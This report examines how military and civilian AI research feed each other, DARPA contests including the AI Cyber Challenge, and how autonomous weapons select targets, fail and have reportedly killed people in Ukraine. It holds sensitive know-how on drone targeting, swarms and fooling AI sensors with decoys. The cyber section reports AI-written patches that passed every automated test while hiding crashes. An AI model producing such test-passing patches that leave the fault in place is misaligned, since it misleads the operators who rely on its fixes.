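Weapons also differ from the systems in these models in whom a disaster harms. Tan suggests that the cancellation result extends to autonomous weapons, but the result depends on a disaster harming the follower as much as the leader. When a drone attacks the wrong target, it harms the people nearby and the force that launched it, while the rival state may lose nothing. The force that launched it therefore has its own reason to test the drone first, unless it expects others to bear most of the harm.

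## How military and civilian research pass technology to each other

Much of the benefit of research reaches people who did not pay for it, including rivals. Economists call this spillover. For example, an engineer who learned her trade on an army grant starts a company, and a foreign firm reads her papers and builds a cheaper version of its product. Most models of a race leave this out, and each competitor in them keeps whatever its money buys. Spillover reduces the advantage a government gains by funding AI to get ahead of another state, but it gives a government that wants safer software for everybody more for its money.

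### People, papers and parts

Experts who move between military and civilian work take unwritten knowledge with them. Sebastian Thrun led the Stanford team that won DARPA's desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, and four years later he started Google's driverless-car project with engineers from several of the competing teams. In the other direction, the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab lieutenant colonels in its reserve in 2025 so that they could advise it on AI, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report by Toh and Ayoub (2026). The Army says the executives will not be involved in its contracts, but Toh and Ayoub think the executives' advice could still lead it to buy more of what their companies sell.

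Published methods spread more widely than people do because anyone can read them. Toh and Ayoub trace Google search and Apple's Siri to military and intelligence research. The link to Siri is direct, since the institute that ran the military project founded the company that Apple bought in 2010. The link to Google is looser, as its founders credited mainly the National Science Foundation in their 1998 paper on the search engine and named DARPA and NASA as additional funders.

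Weapons makers can use civilian components instead of paying to design their own. The Chinese company Unitree builds a wheeled robot "wolf" around a processor from the American firm Nvidia, and an armed version appeared in military drills in Mongolia a few weeks before the robot's launch, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*. Governments can restrict this channel more easily than the others because components are physical goods that customs officers can stop at the border.

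### Government data

States hold some data that no company could collect itself, such as police video from thousands of street cameras. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, examined whether Chinese face-recognition firms that worked for the police used what they gained from that work to build commercial products. The economists matched nearly all such firms to their government contracts and to the official register of new software, then used a neural network to sort the software by intended customer.

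They could not see how much video each firm received, so they counted the high-resolution cameras that the authorities in each area had already bought. They classed contracts from areas with more cameras than the median as data-rich and the rest as data-scarce. Any police contract brings a firm money, reputation and connections, so comparing the two kinds helps isolate the effect of the data.

Firms with data-rich government contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than firms with data-scarce ones. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts. The firms with data-rich contracts also produced more government software, so the extra commercial products did not displace their work for the police.

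Areas with many cameras may differ in other ways, such as by offering firms a better local market. Beraja and colleagues tested and rejected this and several other explanations, but they could not rule out an unmeasured change that coincided with the contract. Another limitation is that they counted registered products, which can be trivial.

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, object that Chinese contracts and regulations tightly limit what firms may do with government data. Firms often train on public, synthetic or proprietary data instead. The objection is weaker if a firm has to return the government's video but can keep the model it trained on it, because the argument made by Beraja and colleagues requires only that either the video or the model be reusable.

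The result has little bearing on today's large language models, which learn mostly from text that companies gather themselves. It is more relevant to software that interprets drone footage. Toh and Ayoub report that the US Army has spent more than $100 million since 2021 on labelled data from Scale AI, whose workers mark what an image contains so that a model can learn from it. Meta later bought 49 per cent of Scale AI and hired its chief executive to run its main AI laboratory. Secrecy rules presumably keep the Army's images out of Meta's models, but staff who move to Meta can bring their experience of labelling data on that scale.

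### A guaranteed first buyer

New technology is often too expensive for ordinary customers until someone has bought it in large quantities. In 1962 the American military and space programmes bought nearly every integrated circuit that American firms made, at about $50 each. By 1968 the average price was below $3 and civilian customers bought most of the output.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how a military customer affects small firms today. The US Air Force gives small firms research awards through two kinds of competition. In conventional competitions, it specifies what it wants, such as a replacement for the silver paint on aircraft. In open competitions, which it added in 2018, firms propose anything they think the Air Force might need.

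Three evaluators score each proposal, and the Air Force funds those that rank above a cutoff. A firm just above the cutoff is much like a firm just below it, so the award itself probably causes most of the later difference between them. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. The main sample has 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award.

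| Outcome by early 2023 | Effect of winning an open award | Effect relative to the sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the award programme | +11.4 percentage points | 69% |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | 178% |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | 79% |
| A highly original patent | +7 points | 194% |

Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They only made a firm more likely to win another award from the same programme.

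Howell and colleagues think the open awards work partly because they may lead to much larger purchases later, a prospect that a young company can mention to investors. The drone maker Anduril got its first federal contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

The estimates cover all kinds of technology, not just AI, and firms near the cutoff may differ from the rest. Some investors who backed a winner might otherwise have backed a firm that narrowly lost. If so, total innovation rose by less than the table suggests. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell held an unpaid Pentagon appointment for the research. The result applies best to small AI companies deciding whether to sell to the armed forces, because a laboratory that raises billions of dollars from investors does not need a small Air Force award to impress them.

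### Whether defence research displaces private research

Public money can also crowd out private money. A firm may let the state pay for work it would have done anyway, and when engineers are scarce, a new military project has to hire them away from civilian projects.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, measured the net effect across industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and across firms in France. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, so a plain correlation would mislead. The economists instead used only the changes in each industry's defence research funding that they could predict from the national total and the industry's usual share of it. National totals change mainly for military reasons, such as a new war, and seldom because one industry is doing well.

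Moretti and colleagues found that when government-funded research rose by 10 per cent, private research in the same industry or firm rose by 5 to 6 per cent. If a state spends $100 million in an industry and firms spend $400 million, another $10 million from the state would lead firms to spend $20 million to $24 million more. Productivity also rose. Private research in the same industry increased in other countries too, which makes defence research less useful for getting ahead of a rival. The study covered OECD countries, which do not include China, so it does not measure how much American spending helps Chinese firms.

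The 5 to 6 per cent estimate does not apply to American AI either, because it comes from industries in which public money was a much larger part of the total. Private investment in American AI is almost fifty times federal spending, so if a 10 per cent rise in federal money raised private investment by 5 to 6 per cent, each additional public dollar would bring in 24 to 29 private ones, which is implausible. Displacement may also be worse in AI than in those industries, because companies already compete hard for the leading researchers.

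### How Army research reached Unitree

The US Army Research Laboratory and other military programmes paid universities to develop four-legged robots that could run over rough ground. One result was Mini Cheetah, a small electric robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its lightly geared motors could sense the force of each step, so it needed neither hydraulics nor costly force sensors in its feet. The researchers published their findings so that others could build on them.

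Reuters reporter Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, reports that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on research funded by the US military, citing a former US defence technology official and three leading researchers from the project. Ben Katz, who helped develop the Mini Cheetah robot, said that the dimensions of Unitree's popular Go series matched it almost "to the millimeter". The research was public, so Unitree did nothing underhanded by using it. The company did not respond to Reuters's questions.

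One of the researchers, Gavin Kenneally, runs a competitor of Unitree, but anyone can check Katz's claim with a ruler. It is harder to know what Unitree would have done without the American designs. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, built an electric robot dog as a student before starting the company in 2016, so he would probably have sold one anyway. The American work may mainly have saved him time and mistakes.

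Kenneally's company, Ghost Robotics, drew on the same Army research and supplies rugged robots to American special forces, but it makes them in small numbers and at high cost. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and its Go2 model started at $1,600. Both companies had the research, so it cannot explain the gap. Martina attributes China's success in such industries to subsidies, clusters of component factories and a tolerance for heavy losses. If the Army had kept the findings secret, it might have slowed Unitree, but American laboratories would have lost access to them too.

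Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot in an exercise with PLA soldiers. Unitree says its robots are for civilian use. Kharon, a company that sells data on business risks, found that Unitree had sold to universities that have supplied equipment to PLA units, though a university can have many other reasons to buy a robot dog. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies, which limits the American military's use of the robots. The US Army had already set aside more than $60,000 for four of them, according to The Wire China. American university laboratories also rely on the robots, because no American company sells anything comparable at a price they can afford.

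Shane (2024), in *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*, reported that lawmakers wanted American military officials to study the threat the robots posed. American research funding may therefore have helped create a weapon that American politicians could later cite to justify more spending.

### Prize contests for driverless cars and fighter pilots

A contest is useful when a government agency can describe the result it wants but does not know who can achieve it. The agency sets a task, decides who may enter, and publishes the scoring rules. Teams build whatever earns points, so those rules largely determine what kind of technology they produce.

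No vehicle finished DARPA's first Grand Challenge, a desert race held in 2004. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after 12 of about 230 kilometres. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a course of similar length. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other cars in a mock town. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon won $2 million.

The military got less from these races than civilians did. Congress wanted a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles to drive themselves by 2015, but the Army missed that goal by a wide margin. Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

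In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, eight teams, from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin to small software firms, trained programs to fly a simulated F-16 and shoot down an opponent with its gun. The winning program, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, then won all five rounds against an experienced F-16 pilot.

The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can provide reliably. The program also tended to attack head-on at a range that safety rules forbid in training. But the work continued after the contest, and in 2023 an AI system flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Shield AI, a maker of military drones, bought Heron in 2021. Toh and Ayoub list it among the start-ups that have since won Navy and Coast Guard contracts.

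### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the AI Cyber Challenge

In the 2016 final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, seven computers attacked one another's software and repaired their own without human help. Teams earned points for breaking into rivals' programs and for keeping their own running. The winning system, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. It then came last in a contest against human hackers. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the successor contest, calls the 2016 event a proof of concept on a "contrived computer architecture", because DARPA had written simplified programs for it.

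The successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Hospitals, power companies and most of the internet depend on such software. The organisers planted flaws modelled on past ones, and the teams' systems had to find and fix them without human help. Forty-two teams entered. DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of the seven finalists, so unlike the 2004 entrants, they did not carry all the risk themselves. The top three shared another $8.5 million, with $4 million going to Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities.

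Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the code and results of all seven finalists. The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams earned 1 or 2 points, depending on speed, for an input that proved a flaw existed, usually by crashing the program, and 3 to 6 points for a working repair. They could also earn points by judging whether a warning about a flaw was genuine and by linking related findings correctly, but they earned none for attacking another team and lost points for inaccurate submissions.

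| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| 63 planted flaws | 54 | 43 |
| Real flaws, DARPA's count in August 2025 | 18 | 11 |
| Real flaws, later count by Zhang and colleagues | 25 | 12 |

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that teams in the August 2025 final found 86 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 68 per cent. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. DARPA counted 11 patches for real flaws, all in programs written in Java. CyberScoop reported that the teams patched none of the real flaws they found in C, the older language that much basic infrastructure uses.

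DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task and compared it with the rewards that companies pay people who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the machines look cheaper than they were, because one flaw could count as several tasks. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, every successful proof, repair, assessment or set of linked findings counted as a task, and several teams often found the same flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws in DARPA's count, excluding salaries.

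Reliability affected the ranking more than technique did. Team Atlanta won with 393 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219. Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori had been competitive until their systems largely stopped scoring partway through, most likely because one program took up about a terabyte of disk space when compiled. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard methods could have finished in the top three if it had kept running. Several of these researchers belonged to competing teams or to the organiser, and Team Atlanta helped pay for the research, but the scores support the point about reliability.

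They also found that a patch can pass every automated test and still be wrong. When they gave the same flaws to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, experts rejected 38 per cent of the patches that had passed. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, and others broke a different part of the program. The more accurate contest systems had error rates of 16 to 21 per cent. These figures come from 2025 software, and newer models do better, but an operator of hospital equipment would still need someone to check the patches.

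### Whether contests speed a race or spread defensive tools

DARPA required the finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge to release their code. Four did so on the day of the results, and the others were to follow within weeks. DARPA also offered $1.4 million for using the systems on important real software. By March 2026 the teams had earned $830,000 of that by finding 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. A repair to Linux protects Chinese users as well as American ones, so this spillover to a rival does the United States little harm unless its own spies were using the flaw.

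Infrastructure companies have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five. One of its researchers said some companies did not see how the systems would fit their equipment, while others could not get permission. Zhang and colleagues add that the contest systems ran on large cloud clusters, which small software projects cannot afford.

Open code can also help attackers, since a program that proves a flaw exists is the first part of an attack. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on how quickly people install repairs. The contest's rules at least pushed teams towards defence by scoring a repair three times as high as a proof, whereas the 2016 rules had also rewarded break-ins.

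Other contests clearly speed up weapons development. In January 2026, DAWG and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit launched a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's orders into instructions for a swarm of drones. Toh and Ayoub report that one of the successful entrants plans to use an OpenAI model to translate spoken commands. The Army is also holding a contest on military uses for humanoid robots (Terrill, 2026).

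A public contest also shows rivals what is possible. DARPA broadcast the AlphaDogfight final live, and ten months later Chinese state media reported that PLA pilots were losing simulated dogfights to an AI opponent. The Chinese system was probably in development before the broadcast, so the timing is only weak evidence that the broadcast led to it. Even so, a sponsor that wants a lead over a rival has a reason to avoid the publicity that a sponsor needs if it wants hospitals to adopt a tool.

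### When the state mostly buys

The AI Cyber Challenge also supports the sceptical view that private companies now do the important research and the state only buys the results. Every finalist used commercial language models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final. In early 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company said it was too dangerous to release publicly. Some finalists were unimpressed and told Cybersecurity Dive that their own tools were far cheaper to run, though they have an interest in saying so.

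In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google contracts to develop military applications of models they had already built. The Pentagon had not paid for the research that made Anthropic's Claude possible, but according to Toh and Ayoub, American forces used Claude in the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, and in February to analyse intelligence and identify targets for strikes on Iran.

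Adapting a civilian product for military use does not always work. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion to turn its augmented-reality headset into equipment for soldiers. Microsoft never produced an effective prototype, and the Army passed the contract to Anduril. Private investors will pay for this kind of adaptation only if they expect the armed forces to buy the result.

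Anduril's defence revenue grew from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025, and in 2026 investors valued the company at $60 billion, about 66 times that revenue. Lockheed Martin's defence revenue was $76 billion. A government can therefore draw private money into weapons even when it mostly acts as a buyer. Howell and colleagues found the same mechanism among much smaller firms.

The Pentagon can also press suppliers to change their rules. Anthropic wanted to bar it from using Claude to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or operate autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted that company policies not limit any lawful military use. Suppliers have influence too. A former senior director at Anduril became under secretary of the Army in September 2025 and promised to stay out of most decisions that affect the company. Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying that year, about twice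 as much as in 2020, though Lockheed still spent more, at $11.7 million.

Toh and Ayoub argue that such ties favour speed over testing, and they fear that a few technology firms will replace the old arms manufacturers as the dominant suppliers. Start-ups already depend on the larger firms. Shield AI, for example, uses key components from Palantir. The Brennan Center campaigns for tighter oversight, and its figures are clearer evidence of the ties' growth than of their effects.

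Bego, in the Chatham House paper, expects defence money to spread the industry out instead. More governments now see dependence on American or Chinese AI as a danger and want alternatives, even ones that perform less well. Bego thinks this could make it harder for the United States and China to dominate the market. Both predictions can come true if a handful of firms dominate Pentagon contracts while Europe and others pay for their own suppliers. In most models of a race, extra competitors make a disaster more likely, but a country willing to accept a weaker system to get a secure supply may have little interest in racing for the most powerful one.

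## How autonomous weapons work and how they fail

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Many of the newest ones combine an explosive charge with a camera, a small computer and a model trained to recognise objects, all of which civilian robots also use. An attack has several steps, and a mistake at one usually carries over to the next.

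### From detection to damage assessment

A drone that searches for missile launchers first has to detect objects. Its camera takes many images a second, and a model marks and scores the parts of each image that may contain an object. Engineers or operators choose the score above which the drone reacts, usually before the flight. With a lower threshold, the drone detects more launchers but also mistakenly reacts to more farm machinery. If the drone has a pilot, the pilot watches the same video and can overrule the software.

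The software then classifies the object. A simple model can choose only among the categories in its training data, so if those don't include combine harvesters, it may label one as the military vehicle it most resembles. Steckler finds that current models recognise familiar types of equipment and personnel reasonably well. Telling a working vehicle from a wreck, or a combatant from a civilian, also requires judging the context. Models that attempt this are still mostly limited to simulations and demonstrations.

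Next, tracking software joins detections from successive images into one path and predicts where the object will go, so the drone doesn't lose a truck that passes behind a tree. If two similar trucks cross, the software may follow the wrong one. An operator can correct the error only while the video link works.

Then someone or something has to decide whether to attack. The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military targets, and only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive relative to the military gain. American pilots reported waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. An autonomous weapon doesn't wait for permission, because its software attacks whatever fits the description its users gave it.

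Enemy jamming can cut a drone's radio link in the last seconds of a strike. Many drones therefore have terminal guidance, which keeps them on course towards a target the pilot has already chosen. But a pilot who has lost the link cannot call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the target.

Finally, the attacker assesses the damage. A drone that explodes on impact cannot record the result, so commanders send another one or compare images from before and after the strike. Software can flag a burnt vehicle but often cannot identify who was inside. Poor assessment leads to repeated attacks on wrecks and to wrong counts of the dead.

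### Who selects the target

The main kinds of system differ in who selects the target and whether anyone can still stop the attack.

| Kind of system | Who selects the target | Can a person stop the attack? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-support system | A person, helped by software | Yes, by not ordering it | Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | A person | Sometimes | A drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot marked |
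| Supervised autonomous weapon | Software | Yes, if there is time | Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles |
| Fully autonomous weapon | Software | No | Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives on enemy radars |

Autonomous weapons do not depend on modern AI. Phalanx and Harpy are decades old and identify targets by simple signals, such as the speed of a missile or the pulses of a radar. Machine learning allows weapons to identify targets that software must recognise by appearance, such as trucks and people.

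The categories overlap in practice. A crew that has two seconds to stop a gun supervises it only in name. A drone that can already recognise vehicles and steer into them may need only a software change to attack without a pilot's approval. Sellers add to the confusion by describing remote control as intelligent autonomy, according to an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found that AI in Ukraine took over single functions, such as recognition or the last stretch of navigation, but typically did not find, select and attack targets on its own.

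### Swarms

In a swarm, drones share what they see and divide up the work without a person steering each one. Each drone might broadcast its position and the targets it has found, and the software might follow a simple rule, such as sending the nearest free drone to each target. If the enemy shoots one down, another takes over its task. A person can set the area and the goal but cannot check dozens of attacks at once. When the Pentagon's drone programme was new, Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that experts therefore expected swarms to push people into supervisory roles.

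Swarms that rely on radio are vulnerable to jamming. Drones that run the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so one good decoy may attract several of them. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* lists swarm operations among the areas where Ukraine is making progress. Steckler considers these operations immature and notes that they still need at least one pilot. The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells drone autonomy, called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026.

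### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose an army watches 10,000 vehicles, 20 of which are missile launchers. Its software detects 95 per cent of the launchers and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 19 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so only 16 per cent of its alerts are right. The supplier could still truthfully say that the software classifies 99 per cent of vehicles correctly.

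So many of the alerts are wrong because launchers are so rare. If intelligence narrowed the search to 500 vehicles, 10 of them launchers, 66 per cent of the same software's alerts would be right. Further checks also help, but less so if they repeat the first system's mistakes.

| Check on the 119 alerts | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
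| None | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Second sensor with unrelated errors | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| Second sensor that repeats half the false alarms | 18 | 50 | 27% |
| Analyst who judges 90% of alerts correctly | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| Hurried analyst who approves every launcher and half the false alarms | 19 | 50 | 28% |

In the row where the two sensors' errors are unrelated, the second sensor has the same error rates as the first. Real sensors' errors are rarely unrelated. For example, an inflatable decoy launcher with a heater inside may fool both an ordinary camera and a thermal one.

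An analyst would need about ten hours to check all 119 alerts at five minutes each, or about 40 minutes at 20 seconds each. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that intelligence officers in the Gaza war had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom the army's Lavender software marked as a suspected militant, even though they knew the software was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The army denied this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that army analysts examined each target independently.

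People approve alerts too readily partly because they lack time, but also because they tend to trust a machine's output over other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. Better software can make this bias worse by giving analysts little practice at rejecting alerts. With two independent sensors, an analyst sees about 18 correct alerts for every wrong one. Superiors may also blame an analyst more for letting a launcher escape than for approving what the software proposed.

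During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing three airmen. The crews could have intervened, but a Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it.

### Why tests miss failures

Error rates such as 95 and 1 per cent come from tests, and a battlefield may differ from the test site in ways nobody recorded. Waymo trains its driverless cars on more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where they will operate, and still employs people to advise the cars remotely. No army has comparable data for a country it has not fought in. Dust, smoke and ruined buildings also change the images a drone's camera captures.

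An enemy will try to make the software fail. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russian and Ukrainian troops use inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. China is reportedly training soldiers to exploit weaknesses in AI. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, warns that testing a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it will behave against an active adversary. It recommends software that searches simulations for situations where a weapon fails. Such tools exist for civilian systems, but developers still have to extend them to cover jamming and blocked sensors.

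Frequent updates also make a weapon's reliability harder to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon makes a certain mistake less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials without that mistake. An update can change the weapon's behaviour, so some or all of those trials may no longer count. Fixing one fault can also create another. When researchers trained driverless cars on crash data, the cars swerved so hard to avoid accidents that they crashed more often.

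Agentic AI systems, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, are even harder to test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them. These concern whether testers can specify what a system should do, whether it stays stable, whether its parts can be assessed separately and then combined, and whether people can supervise it. All eight are less reliable for agentic systems, so accurate test results may still not show that a system is acceptable. The review covers command software, but the assumption of stability is also less reliable for a drone whose model changes every few weeks.

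Ukraine has partly avoided the problem by testing cheap drones in combat. It has cut approval times from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if a drone goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." That approach makes sense when a pilot chooses the targets and a failure usually means losing one inexpensive drone. It is much riskier when software chooses the targets, because a fault may not be discovered until a drone has killed a civilian.

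### When orders outrun tests

Large government orders with short deadlines give officials a reason to buy whatever is ready. Early testing had not prepared the Switchblade, the main drone in the Pentagon's Replicator programme, for the jamming it met in Ukraine. Steckler warns that extra money can cause a "rush to failure", in which the Pentagon buys immature technology or falls back on expensive, familiar systems. He infers that this plausibly contributed to Replicator's choice of aircraft, though the programme's bureaucratic problems may also explain the choice.

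A better-documented case of haste is THAAD, an American missile defence system that predates modern AI. Lockheed won the contract to build it in 1992 and began testing in 1995. After years of failed tests, the company told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the failures. The first system did not enter service until 2008.

Speed does not always have this result. SpektreWorks, a small American company, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 to build LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later, and Steckler considers it a promising example of fast, cheap production. But copying a design that others had already used in war is easier to do quickly than developing software that chooses targets.

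In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered that its main weapons testing office lose nearly 74 per cent of its staff and 80 per cent of its budget. If Congress gives the drone office DAWG even a small part of its requested funding increase, a smaller testing staff will have more autonomous systems to examine. Two former directors of the testing office have warned that troops may receive new equipment that fails in combat.

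There is no publicly documented case of a funding deadline causing an autonomous weapon to attack the wrong target. Evidence is limited, partly because armed forces publish few test results and partly because very few weapons that choose their own targets have been used in combat.

### The killings in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented recent case is from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials and on experts who examined the wreckage. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station, and its software was then supposed to pick the final target, such as a propane tank.

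The drone flew in a group of about six. They carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they sent no radio signals. This suggests that nobody was steering them, though an ordinary cruise missile on a fixed course could look the same. It also suggests that the drones were not coordinating with each other as a swarm. Ukrainian officials said the drone's computer was unencrypted and held images of the terrain, along with code showing which kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack. That code is stronger evidence of autonomy than the lack of radio signals.

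The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia recognised its Jetson Orin computer in the *Times*'s photographs. This confirms the part but not what the software did. The *Times* did not publish pictures of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the account of its code comes from one side in the war. The evidence that the drone acted autonomously is strong, but no neutral investigator has publicly confirmed that it did.

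The drone also missed, failing to get round a building near the station and exploding beside it. If the Ukrainian account is right, a person chose to attack a petrol station and the drone then navigated badly, so a more accurate recognition model would not have prevented the deaths.

### Other reports from Ukraine, Iran and South Asia

Ukraine may have killed people with autonomous drones earlier. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a single test of quadcopters that flew to the front line and switched on a "Terminator" mode, in which they would attack any target in a set area. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) places the test two years before *New Scientist* reported it in June 2026. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили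 російських військових* (2026) adds that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. This remains an allegation by a company that sells drones, and finding bodies in a combat zone is weak evidence of which weapon killed them.

Other claims are about what weapons can do rather than what they have done. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, but nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes Russia's widely used Lancet drone as "reportedly" capable of autonomous targeting. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, published with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, distinguishes Russian weapons that stay locked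 on a target after losing their link from newer ones that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can search for targets themselves. Ukraine has found a Jetson Orin, a computer that can interpret images, in a new Russian cruise missile, but this does not prove that the missile selects its own targets. Missiles can also use images to navigate, as American Tomahawks did in the 1980s by matching camera images to stored ones.

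Nearly all drones in the Ukraine war still depend on people. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day and trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes battlefields with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones as plausible within a few years.

The clearest evidence from the Middle East concerns decision support. American forces used Maven to speed up targeting in Iran and struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war. One airstrike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 175 children and teachers, and the US military opened a formal investigation. Steckler does not attribute the strike to AI, so it should not count as a known AI failure.

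In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air defences with Harops, Israeli-made drones that can either home in on radar signals or follow an operator's commands. Public accounts do not establish which mode India used, so these attacks are not confirmed autonomous strikes.

### Arguments over lawfulness and ethics

Critics' main fear is that autonomous weapons will kill people whom the law protects. The software may recognise a rifle but miss that the person holding it is surrendering, and it has no reliable way to weigh civilian lives against a military gain. McAuliffe worries that the pressure to use more autonomous drones will displace human judgement on both matters. Defenders reply that soldiers also make these mistakes, sometimes out of fear, exhaustion or revenge, and that a precise drone may replace an artillery barrage that would have harmed more civilians.

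CSIS estimated in 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although the strikes remained imprecise. This is mainly evidence that software helps drones reach targets people have already chosen, and it does not show whether software would choose lawful targets itself. The risk to civilians also depends on location. Software that looks for warships in the open sea is much less likely to kill civilians than software that looks for armed men in a town.

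The military publication Small Wars Journal asks whether the programmer, the commander or the government that permitted the test is responsible for a machine's choice. A state remains responsible for how its forces use a weapon. But convicting a person of a war crime usually requires proof of intent or knowledge, and a commander who relied on an officially approved system may have had neither. Individual responsibility is easier to assign in a case like Zaporizhzhia, where an operator apparently chose the petrol station, than in a test where people chose only an area.

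These weapons could also spread because their parts are cheap. The Jetson Orin computer costs a few hundred dollars, and The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The forecasting company Stratfor expects global powers to lead at first because they can test their systems in war zones, and it expects smaller states to benefit less. This is plausible for weapons that must work reliably, but an armed group that doesn't care whom it kills needs far less data and testing.

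The strongest practical argument for unmanned weapons is that they keep soldiers out of danger. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* identifies this as their main purpose in Ukraine, which is short of troops and did not choose the war. Critics answer that leaders may use force more readily when few of their own soldiers can die. Both arguments can be right, because reducing a defender's casualties is useful, but the same reduction makes it politically easier to attack. But autonomy may add little to this effect, since a remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot away from the target.

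Autonomous weapons are easiest to justify for defence against mass drone attacks, because the drones have nobody aboard and a crew facing a hundred of them may not have time to approve each shot. The Patriot losses show that friendly aircraft are still at risk, and debris can fall on people below. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but would permit others with limits on what they target and on where and how long they operate.

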